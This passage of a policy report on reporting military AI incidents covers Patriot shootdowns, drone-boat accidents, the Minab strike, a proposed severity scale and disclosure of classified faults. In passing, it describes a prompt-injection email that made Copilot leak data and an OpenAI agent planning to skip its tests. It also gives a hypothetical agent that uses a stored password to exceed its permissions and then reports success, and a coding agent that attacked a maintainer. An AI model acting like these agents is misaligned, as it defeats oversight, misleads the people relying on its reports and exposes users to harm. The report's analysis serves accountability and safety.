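The Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when the Patriot's radar misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

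The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors:

- the broad criteria for classifying missiles
- the rules of engagement for such missiles
- firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's operation on its own, without direct links to its headquarters
- the battery's IFF procedures
- the fault in the Tornado's own IFF
- the aircraft's route and the control of the airspace
- misleading instructions for aircrew about flying without IFF

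Some of these causes have more to do with people than with software. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that every coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their transponder had failed, most likely because it had lost power in a way that triggered no cockpit warning.

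Officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the British defense minister who presented the RAF's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The two countries had shared their evidence, so their accounts differed mainly in emphasis. But an analyst who read only the American statement could classify the accident as an aircraft equipment fault and miss the role of automation.

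The public findings on the F/A-18 are much less detailed. Two Patriot batteries mistook it for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers broke the standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a public summary, which left out the reason for the mistake. The Defense Science Board, which saw classified material on both cases, wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and recommended giving crews more control.

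According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. Software upgrades had not fully fixed this, and the warnings had not reached the people who trained the crews. The Army had also gradually automated the system over 25 years without rethinking the crew's job. The Army's own inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. On this account, the crews did roughly what the Army had taught them to do, so neither "operator error" nor "software error" would have been a good answer on an incident form that offered only those two choices.

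A crew can also trust software too little, so more human control doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) treats distrust as a hazard in air and missile defense. A crew that remembered the Tornado shootdown might wait too long to fire at a real missile. The investigation might then blame the crew, even though they had learned to wait from an earlier software failure.

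The US Navy's drone boat accidents in 2025 had a similar mixture of causes. In a July test off California, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, whose captain went into the water but declined medical attention.

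The collision became public because Reuters published videos of it that August. A trade publication had already reported the capsizing. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, cites a dozen people familiar with the program. One of them attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and the outside software that controlled them. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, but it did not explain why, so the pause is weak evidence about what caused the accidents.

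An OECD service that tracks AI incidents through the news added an entry, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), dated the same day as the Reuters report. Without the leak, the OECD would probably have had no entry on the collision. The entry's AI-written summary is also incomplete, because it attributes both accidents to software glitches and leaves out the reported human error.

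### What is known about the Minab school strike

The best-known recent case is harder to classify. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. No published official inquiry has found that AI caused the strike, though many people have blamed AI for it.

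Lawmakers told CNN, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that an outside general submitted an investigation report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October, so everything known about its findings comes from leaks.

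The New York Times (2026) used satellite images and verified video to show that a precision strike badly damaged the school at about the same time as missiles hit the naval base beside it. A Washington Post analysis, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016. Reporters have since agreed that the US military was using old information about the target.

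They have not agreed about AI. In March, officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which probably resulted from a common human error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and others. Albergotti added that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search could have found the school.

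In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note in the targeting data identifying the school. In September, officials involved in the unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that old intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline goes further than Bloomberg's report, which listed overreliance on AI as one of four factors. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus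 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Claim about Minab | Basis as of late October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A US strike hit the school | Images, verified video and officials' accounts, but no formal US acceptance of blame |
| The target information was years out of date | Several news organizations, citing officials and satellite images |
| Officials bypassed software warnings | Three unnamed sources, through CNN |
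| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg |
| Overreliance on AI contributed | Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished inquiry |
| A human made the final decision | The belief of retired general David Petraeus, not a published finding |
| AI was the main cause | Inference by critics |

The March and September accounts may both be right. If analysts had left the school on a target list as part of a naval base, Maven could have recommended it from their bad data, and a hurried officer could have trusted the recommendation. This is also an inference. It would mean that people made the original mistake, software passed it on, and people ignored other software meant to catch it.

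In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible and compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. US forces can clearly make terrible targeting mistakes without a system like today's Maven. Maven may still contribute to such mistakes, because it can help US forces make more decisions in a day.

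In March, an officer asked to classify Minab as either an AI incident or an ordinary targeting error would probably have chosen targeting error, but might have wanted to change that answer by September. Under the House bill's definition, an event counts only if an AI system caused the harm or otherwise behaved badly, so its status could depend on a fact that took investigators months to find. The first report therefore needs to allow "unknown" as an answer.

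The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics have made broader claims about AI and civilian damage elsewhere in the Iran campaign. Maven's wide use makes such claims plausible but doesn't show what happened in any particular strike. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. Future errors may therefore involve one AI system that proposed a target and another that failed to detect the mistake.

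### Deception that looks like malfunction

Pentagon rules require everyone to treat a nuclear weapon incident as a hostile act until they know otherwise. This is sensible when incidents are rare. Wrong labels on a drone feed are too common for an army to treat each one as an attack, but if it treated them all as ordinary errors, it would miss real attacks.

Enemies have always tried to fool the people who look for targets, and now they try to fool targeting software too. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone specialist quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. When the software misses a tank, the operator may not know whether the cause was a poor model, bad weather or effective Russian concealment.

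Language models have their own weakness, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent will read. Researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot agent leak sensitive information without the user's knowledge. If a similar attack made a military AI agent send a supply plan to the wrong address, a commander might mistake the attack for an embarrassing malfunction.

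Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors from mistakes in how it understood or acted on information. A single prompt injection can involve all three if a developer fails to filter the input, an attacker writes hostile text, and the agent misreads that text as an order. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, access to the system, and details of the tools it used, which public incident databases rarely provide.

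The Pentagon's mishap rules exempt damage from direct enemy action, so a unit that blamed a decoy for a failure could keep a real software weakness out of the accident figures. Mistaking a fault for enemy action is also dangerous. In the Tornado case there was no deception, and the crew mistook an aircraft with a broken transponder for an enemy.

### How many reports a low threshold would create

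After 1959, the US armed services submitted about 130 reports of nuclear accidents and incidents a year, few enough for one person to read them all. The number of AI reports could be far higher.

AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning during an evaluation included a plan to skip the tests its code was supposed to pass. Suppose that one hypothetical model cheats in 1% of its runs and another in 60%.

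Suppose also that military staff start 100,000 agent runs a day. That is one run for every five people who use GenAI.mil almost daily. If every case of cheating requires a report, the two rates give:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 reports a day

100,000 × 0.6 = 60,000 reports a day

Even the lower figure, 1,000 reports a day, is more than seven years' worth of those nuclear reports. If each report took five minutes to review, 1,000 reports would take about ten analysts an eight-hour day, and 60,000 would take 625 analysts.

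The calculation assumes that somebody notices every case, which is unlikely. The total could also depend heavily on which model the department buys. If it switched from the first model to the second, reports would rise 60-fold in a day without any change in the work. An analyst who didn't know about the switch might think the whole force had become careless.

A higher threshold for urgent reports would help. If only one in 1,000 cases of cheating could affect a weapon, a person or a safety check, there would be one urgent report a day at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one. But a person or program would still have to pick out those cases, and could make mistakes.

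A large number of AI incidents is easier to manage when many of them share a fault. A thousand cases of cheating by one model might come from a handful of recurring behaviors, and an analyst could record each behavior as one fault with a running count. This suits software because developers can apply one correction to every copy. It would be a poor way to record nuclear accidents, where each crash needs its own investigation.

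### What survives of the analogy

The analogy with nuclear accidents works best for events that kill people or nearly do. The Minab strike happened at a known place and time, and the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to an Associated Press account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As with a Broken Arrow, someone could have sent an urgent report that day without knowing whether Maven had recommended the target, and explained the cause later.

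For most other AI failures, Dull Sword, with its routine reports of faulty equipment, is a better model than Broken Arrow. It would still need changes, because it relies on a person to notice a fault and write it up, and it was never designed to handle a thousand reports a day.

The organizational lessons of the nuclear record carry over best to AI. Sandia's engineers warned for years about weapons that were unsafe in a fire. The Patriot's testers had found that it misclassified aircraft, and its IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the IFF. In both cases people had reported the hazard, but nobody was required to act on the reports, so a faster alert would have made little difference.

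## A severity scale for military AI failures, built and tested

A severity scale could have forced the Army to act on the early warnings about the Patriot, if one of its levels had required fixing the fault or switching off the function. Existing AI scales impose no such duties because researchers built them to study incidents afterwards. They are still the best place to start, because their makers have already run into many of the problems a military scale would have.

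### What the existing scales measure

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made an early severity scale. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an event is "severe" if a small number of people "were or were almost" gravely injured or killed. A strike that kills an ambulance crew could therefore get the same grade as a false label that an operator rejects. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, fixed this by separating harm that definitely occurred from near misses, but left severity and how far a harm spreads to later versions.

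The MIT AI Incident Tracker built its own severity scale on CSET's categories. The current version, described in its *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 types of harm with five levels each: Negligible, Minor, Substantial, Severe and Catastrophic. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and assigns the ratings. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. Those ratings used a scale of 0 to 10, which the tracker replaced with the five levels two months later (AI Incident Tracker, *June 2025 Update*, 2025).

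*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks with a rubric based on the work of CSET and Mylius. In that rubric, 1 to 99 casualties is Substantial, 100 to a million deaths is Severe, and more than a million is Catastrophic. Levels this wide suit a survey about risks to the whole of society, but an armed force using them would put the Minab school strike in the same level as the destruction of a city.

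The MIT AI Incident Tracker also has a national-security scale, described in its *NatSec Impact Framework*, for grading an incident's impact on the main target country. The scale covers effects on infrastructure, intelligence, government functions, the economy and social stability, and records how imminent, novel and autonomous the threat was.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues used the overall grade from the national-security scale to measure the severity of 75 self-driving-vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Of these, 33 were Negligible, 39 were Minor and three were Substantial, so 96% were in the two lowest levels. None was Severe, although the 75 included a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Both crashes were graded below an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its software, which was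 one of the three Substantial incidents.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the grade probably reflects an incident's effect on society or regulation more than physical harm. The 96% is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous self-driving cars are, but it illustrates the risk of choosing the wrong measure. An army can lose a drone or hit an ambulance and still win its campaign, so a military scale that graded AI failures by their effect on the campaign would give nearly all of them the lowest grade.

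Even a well-chosen scale will probably place most incidents at its lowest levels, since most failures do little harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had the lowest positive rating and 10 had the highest. A scale for military AI therefore needs a criterion besides harm to distinguish trivial errors from warning signs.

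### Criteria for international escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) came closer to an incident code in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, checked them against the regulations in force in April 2026, and tried them on ten incidents. A series of questions sorts each incident into "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

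Three of their ideas would suit an armed force. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), trigger escalation before anyone is harmed. Incidents with the same root cause can count as one larger incident. A near miss can produce an alert if it exposes a fault that other systems share.

Gomez and colleagues tested a case involving Lavender and The Gospel, systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets, but the test ended before it reached any of these ideas. They don't themselves propose excluding military AI, but their criteria follow the exclusions in existing law, so the case was a "discard" whatever harm the systems had done.

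### Three scores for one event

The scale below is an illustration created for this report. No armed force uses it, and its thresholds are starting points for debate.

The scale covers any event in which an AI system, or older software that identifies targets automatically, gave a wrong output, acted outside its limits or failed to act. It also covers events where nobody can yet rule this out, so investigators could grade a strike like Minab before establishing what Maven did. They don't have to decide whether the failure was an accident or an attack. Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria, because the people who first sort incidents can rarely determine it.

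The grader then scores three things separately.

**Harm done** is the worst harm that actually happened, rated from 0 to 5. It covers everyone the event hurt, including foreign civilians, except enemy fighters whom the force meant to attack.

**Safeguards left** is the number of independent safeguards that still stood between the fault and a death or the loss of something essential, such as a command network. Two safeguards count as one if a single cause could defeat both, as the bomber's breakup did at Goldsboro. If the fault could not have led to anything that serious, the event goes in the safest row of the table below.

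**Shared copies** is the number of fielded systems with the same fault. For software that runs centrally, like Maven, the grader counts user accounts instead. The grader assumes every copy of the same version has the fault until someone shows otherwise.

Safeguards and copies together give a danger grade:

| Safeguards left | One copy | 2 to 99 copies | 100 or more copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
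| Two or more, or no serious harm possible | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The number of copies matters most when no safeguard is left. Suppose each of the runaway drones has a 1% chance of killing someone whenever it loses its radio link. A single drone that loses its link once will probably kill no one, but if all 2,000 lose their links once, about 20 of them will kill someone.

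European aviation authorities also assess danger separately from damage. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) has them assess how severe the accident could have been and how effective the barriers against it were. The number of copies matters less there, because an incident such as an early descent usually involves only one airliner.

Graders can count safeguards only if they know what they are, so the program office would have to list them before fielding the system. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a similar approach for AI companies, which would write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model and then report any event that weakened a claim in it.

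### Why the highest score wins

The event's level is the higher of its two grades:

level = max(harm grade, danger grade)

Regardless of this rule, an event is Level 5 if the failure could make a government believe that a nuclear attack or a major war is starting, or if it affects nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Existing nuclear reporting requirements still apply, and the unit sends those reports first.

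Severity labels give only an order, as Giudici and colleagues point out, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The obvious alternatives, adding or averaging the grades, treat the levels as quantities and so assume the steps are equal.

Adding also makes the total depend heavily on the weights. Abraham and colleagues gave their four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, so 50 Negligible incidents count as much as one Severe incident. With those weights, the 75 self-driving incidents add up to 180. Regrading just the two fatal crashes as Severe would raise the total to at least 274.

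Averaging can make a disaster look minor when its other scores are low, and CISA's formula for cyber incidents can do the same. Giudici and colleagues reproduce three of the tracker's ratings for a 2018 incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew. The incident scored 4 for physical harm but only 1 each for malicious content and privacy, which averages to 2, or Minor.

INES uses the highest result, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker lets users select incidents in which any one type of harm passed a chosen level. But taking the highest score does not account for combinations of harms. In the tests by Gomez and colleagues, two incidents scored Level 3 for several types of harm at once but did not reach Level 4 for any, so both would stay at Level 3. A military grader who thinks a combination of harms deserves a higher level should be able to raise it by one, with a written reason.

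Under this rule, random errors are also more likely to make the level too high than too low. Suppose both grades should be 2, and a grader has a 10% chance of setting each too high and a 10% chance of setting each too low. If the errors are independent, the level will be too high 19% of the time and too low only 1% of the time. This is acceptable for an alarm, but it's a good reason to check the level later.

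### What each level requires

The dollar thresholds come from the mishap classes.

| Level | Harm done | First report | Recipient | Required action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Automatic log entry | Program office, as a monthly count | Investigate if the count leaves its normal range |
| 1 | First aid, under $60,000 in damage, or disruption that lasts less than a day | 15 days | Program office | Record the event under the fault that caused it |
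| 2 | An injury that costs working time, $60,000 to $2.5 million in damage, or longer disruption | 72 hours | Program office and the service's safety center | Suspend the copy involved and find out which others share the fault |
| 3 | A permanent disability, $2.5 million or more in damage, or a failed mission | 24 hours | The same, plus the Pentagon's AI incident official | Warn every user, and switch off the affected function or add a second human check until a fix passes a test |
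| 4 | One to nine deaths | 30 minutes | The same, plus the service's operations center | Suspend the affected function in every copy until a fix passes a test |
| 5 | Ten or more deaths, or the override | 15 minutes, or 5 under the override | The same, plus the National Military Command Center | As for Level 4, and also check every other system that uses the same model |

The reporting clock starts when anyone in the force has reason to suspect the event. The deadlines at Levels 4 and 5 match those for the nuclear codes, and the longer ones are closer to civilian proposals. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents to 15 days for the most benign, and the 2025 proposal would also give companies 24 hours. A day is too long after a strike that killed the wrong people, because at the average rate of the Iran campaign, US forces would have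 hit about 340 more targets by then.

Where possible, suspension applies to a single function rather than the whole system, because switching off a whole system can also kill people. In 2003, for example, most of the Patriot's engagements were against real Iraqi missiles. A commander who can't do without the function can sign a seven-day exemption, which goes to the same recipients as the report. At Level 5, only the defense secretary can sign one.

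Level 0 needs a special rule because targeting software makes mistakes frequently. If testers predicted a kind of error and its rate, errors of that kind stay in the monthly count, whatever danger grade they would otherwise get. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar practice at banks, which act on fraud when losses exceed a set tolerance. A new kind of error gets its own grade, as does any error that involves friendly forces or something protected, such as an ambulance. Further cases of the same fault add to its count and need a new report only if they would raise its level.

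### Five graded cases

The Patriot and drone-boat cases are real, and the other three are invented.

When a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, two airmen died, which gives a harm grade of 4. No safeguard was left, and about 60 Patriot units may have had the same criteria for identifying missiles, so the danger grade is 3. The event is Level 4, so the Army would have had to suspend the Patriot's classification of aircraft as anti-radiation missiles or sign an exemption. Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot shot down the American F/A-18. The public findings don't explain that second mistake, so nobody can say whether a suspension would have prevented it, but someone would have had to look at the software before it happened.

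**A drone-boat collision.** The Navy hasn't published the cost of the 2025 collision off California, so the harm grade could be anything from 1 to 3. Nothing stopped one boat from hitting the other. If the faulty software was on between 2 and 99 boats, the danger grade is 3, and the event is Level 3 whatever the repairs cost. People evidently did work close to the drone boats, since another one had tipped a support boat's captain into the water a few weeks earlier. If a grader still considered the test area clear of people, that would count as one remaining safeguard and could lower the level to 2.

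**A wrong target caught by an analyst.** In the earlier ambulance example, the software labeled an ambulance as a launcher and an analyst rejected the label. The harm grade is 0. The event is Level 3 because the analyst was the last safeguard and the software has more than 100,000 users. Every user would get a warning that the software confuses ambulances with launchers, which is probably the most useful response. Another grader might count a lawyer who reviews each strike as a second safeguard, which would make the event Level 1. The lawyer should count only if they see the image and not just the software's label.

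**An agent that exceeds its permissions.** An AI agent on a classified network is allowed to read ammunition orders but not change them. It finds a stored password, uses it to redirect a shipment of artillery shells, and reports that it has solved a shortage. A clerk notices the next morning and reverses the order before the trucks leave. There are 300 copies of the agent.

This case would probably cause the most disagreement. The harm grade is 1. The event is Level 3 if the clerk was doing a required check, because one safeguard was left, and Level 4 if the clerk just happened to open the file, because none was. A grader who doesn't believe a missing shipment could get anyone killed would choose Level 1. In a comparable case, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues rated it "alert" rather than "escalate", although losing control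 of a model is one of their triggers for immediate escalation.

An AI system that combines satellite and radar data falsely reports that a nuclear-armed country has launched missiles at the United States. Officers check two independent sensors, see no launch and dismiss the warning after four minutes. The harm grade is 0. The danger grade is also 0, because two safeguards were left and there is only one such system, but the scale's override makes the incident Level 5.

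Suspension is required even though the officers handled the warning well, because a false alarm can prompt military action before anyone identifies it as false. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the live displays of the North American air defense command as a Soviet attack, and fighters took off before officers established that it was false. Another false alarm might come during a crisis, when people are readier to believe it. Suspension means removing the AI system's output from the warning displays and leaving the radars on.

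| Case | Harm grade | Safeguards left | Copies | Level | Other level a grader could defend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot shootdown | 4 | None | About 60 | 4 | None |
| Drone-boat collision | 1 to 3 | None | 2 to 99 (assumed) | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong target caught | 0 | One | Over 100,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent exceeding permissions | 1 | One | 300 | 3 | 1 or 4 |
| False missile warning | 0 | Two | 1 | 5 | 0, without the override |

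The runaway drone from the earlier example would be Level 4 because it had no safeguards left and 2,000 copies of it exist. Under the mishap classes, the same crash is Class E.

### Testing whether graders agree

A scale isn't much use if the level depends on who is on duty. The usual test is to give several people the same written cases, have them grade separately, and compare the results. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but people can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

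kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Abraham and colleagues used it to compare two records of self-driving incidents, the AI Incident Database and the crash reports that companies must file in California. They sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, once from each record. The two results matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%:

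(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

The same method produced almost unrelated results because the records were so different. Military graders would therefore need the same file on each case. A grader with only the press reports could reach a very different grade from one with the logs.

Human graders do better than that. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), raters coded a sample of 150 AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on which incidents to flag as worst cases. This suggests that military graders would mostly agree about the harm done but disagree about safeguards, as the five cases also suggest. A test should measure agreement on each score separately to show which definitions need rewriting.

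A test that used ordinary incidents would make almost any scale look reliable, because most of the incidents would be low-level. If two graders each put 96% of cases in a "low" group and 4% in a "high" group at random, they would still agree 92% of the time. It would be better to write 60 cases, ten for each level, and to check especially whether graders agree on which events are Level 4 or above, because suspension of every copy begins at Level 4. A disagreement between Levels 0 and 1 matters very little.

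Graders should also grade each case twice, first with what a unit would know after an hour and then with what investigators would know after a month. Gomez and colleagues did something like this when they asked what evidence was available at different times, and changed details of each incident to see which changes would reverse the result. A large gap between the early and late grades would mean that units are being asked for the wrong facts in their first reports.

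A language model could do the first sorting of minor events, which might number a thousand a day. According to the MIT tracker, its classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. People would still need to check a random sample, and the model should come from a different family than the system it grades, because two models from the same family may miss the same errors.

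### Revising a provisional grade

The first grade would often be a range, such as "Level 3, possibly 4". The unit then meets the reporting deadline and takes the action required for the higher level. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives no estimate of a harm when the plausible range is too wide or experts can't agree, and treats the lack of an estimate as a finding. An armed force can't wait for certainty before grading, but it can label a grade "unresolved" if the range covers more than two levels, and send investigators to those cases first.

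Anyone who handles the report can raise the grade, but lowering it requires the agreement of an office outside the unit and the program, much as Air Force investigators need the Safety Center's consent to lower a flagword. The record keeps every earlier grade with its date and the reason for the change. If the agent's 300 copies turn out to be 12, for example, the event drops from Level 3 to Level 2, and a later reader can see that the grade changed only because the count was corrected.

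### The objection that one number hides too much

Level 4 includes both a shootdown that killed two airmen and a drone that broke up against a tree. The airmen's relatives might reasonably find that offensive, and a minister who heard only "two Level 4 events" would not know whether anyone had died. Gomez and colleagues concede that their own framework, by using a numerical scale, also treats very different harms as comparable.

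The three scores should stay attached to the level. The drone would be "Level 4: harm 1, no safeguards left, 2,000 copies", which is short enough for an urgent message. The level should be used only to set the deadline and the required action, because people need to agree on one number for those. Statistics should use the separate scores. For example, a table of deaths should use the harm grades, because the number of Level 4 events is a poor guide to how many people died.

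The objection still partly holds for harms that the scale hardly covers. A chatbot that slowly makes planners overconfident may never cause an event that anyone can grade. Gomez and colleagues call such problems standing conditions and argue that someone has to monitor their rate over time. The monthly count tracks that rate only for errors that the software can log.

### The objection that commanders will grade down

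A commander has an obvious incentive to choose a lower grade, because a high one can take away a system needed that night. The program office has its own reasons to lower the grade by counting one more safeguard or fewer copies of the system. Asking either of them to be objective is unlikely to work.

The unit therefore shouldn't choose the final grade. It would report facts that are hard to slant, such as who was hurt, what the software did and what stopped it, and a grader outside the program would set the level. The number of copies would come from the record of software versions. Auditors could also regrade a random sample of low-level events from the original logs. They would have reason to look at a unit whose grades kept rising on review.

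The signed exemption should encourage accurate reporting more than any audit would. A commander who believes that suspending the software will get people killed could otherwise keep it running only by calling a Level 4 event a Level 2. The exemption lets the commander report the event as Level 4, keep the function for a week and take responsibility for the decision. Some commanders would sign every time, but their superiors would at least have a list of the faults being tolerated.

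## Who should be told about a classified AI incident

Every recipient in the scale's table works for the Pentagon. The table leaves out the company that made the model, Congress, allies and the public. If the incident happened on a classified network, an officer may mark the whole file secret, including the description of a fault in software that other people are still relying on.

A file on an AI incident describes the fault, but also the mission, the unit and the data the model was processing, and few outsiders need all of that. It makes more sense to ask what each audience needs than to make a single decision about whether the whole incident is secret.

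### One fault on two networks

In a hypothetical case, an army uses a commercial language model on a secret-level network to draft plans for loading ammunition. One plan puts two kinds of explosive 4 meters apart when the rules require 40. A sergeant notices the error before anyone loads the truck. Engineers find that when a long table runs over a page break, the model sometimes takes a number from the wrong column.

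This is a Level 3 incident because the sergeant was the last safeguard and 4,000 soldiers use the model. The army warns all of them.

The company sells nearly the same model to the public. Pharmacists look up doses with it, and chemical warehouses use it to plan their storage. Suppose it has two million civilian users, every user on both networks gives it one such table a day, and it misreads one table in 10,000:

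4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4 misreadings a day on the military network

2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 200 misreadings a day everywhere else

If the army says nothing for 60 days while it investigates, civilians will get 12,000 wrong numbers with no warning to check them. Most will do no harm, but a few could be drug doses. The army has little reason to hurry, since its own users already know.

The types of ammunition and the truck's destination may well be secret, but the way the model reads a table isn't. The army can show the fault without the secret details by reproducing it. A tester makes up a table of paint prices with the same layout and gives it to the civilian model on an ordinary computer. If the model reads the wrong column again, the army can send that test to the company the same day, because it contains no military information.

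If the civilian model answers correctly, the fault may come from the military version's settings or extra training. But a few correct answers would prove little. If a fault appears once in 10,000 tables, the tester needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The tester should therefore let a program run overnight.

Some proposed rules would miss this case. Anyone applying the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested would check at the second step whether the law excludes an incident, as it often does for military AI. They wouldn't check whether a near miss exposed a fault in other systems until the eighth step, so the loading plan could be excluded before anyone thought of the pharmacists.

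Something similar has happened with ordinary software. The US National Security Agency kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it wanted to use for spying. In April 2017 a group of hackers published the agency's tool, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. An earlier warning would at least have given them more time to do so.

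### What developers and the government would tell each other

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) details the proposal for "national security cases". A company would have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakened its case for a model. The deadline resembles those in other dangerous industries. US laboratories have 24 hours to report an escaped organism, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

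The agency would first coordinate any emergency response. It could then examine the model and its logs to find the cause, and order every relevant company to fix the same weakness, including those that had reported nothing.

Ortega describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The event counts as an incident because the company had claimed that its guardrails would prevent this. The company calls the agency six hours after discovering it. Once the danger has passed, the agency traces the failure to a new way around the model's safety filter. It then requires AI companies to test their models against that method before release.

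The power to order fixes across a whole industry would be very useful in the ammunition case, but the regime doesn't cover it, for two reasons. The regime requires companies to report to the government, and here the army found the fault. It also covers only extreme threats to national security from publicly released models. A misread table in a pharmacy probably wouldn't weaken any claim in a national security case, even if the company discovered the error first.

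The regime would therefore need a way for the military to report faults in commercial models back to the agency, and a lower threshold for reporting them. The Pentagon could send the agency its paint-price table, and the agency would tell the company to fix the fault without saying who had found it. Companies should also have to tell the Pentagon about faults they fix in the civilian version, because a classified network may still be running last month's model.

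Ortega acknowledges that companies would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, since an event can't weaken a claim that nobody made. The agency could address this by reviewing each case before release. Ortega leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event counts, and whether the agency would have the technical staff to investigate it.

### Seven audiences

The division below is a suggestion, and no armed force uses it.

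| Audience | What it needs | When | What the military can withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other units with the same model | The fault, how to spot it and how to work around it | Within hours | The mission and the unit |
| The developer | The model version, its settings and an example that reproduces the fault | Within a day | The mission and the original data |
| An independent investigator | Everything, including the original logs | Logs at once, interviews within days | Almost nothing |
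| Congress | The harm, the cause, the number of copies and any signed exemption | Within days for a death, otherwise every quarter | The exact steps that trigger the fault |
| Allies who use the model or operate near it | The fault and the workaround | At the same time as US units | The mission, unless they are part of it |
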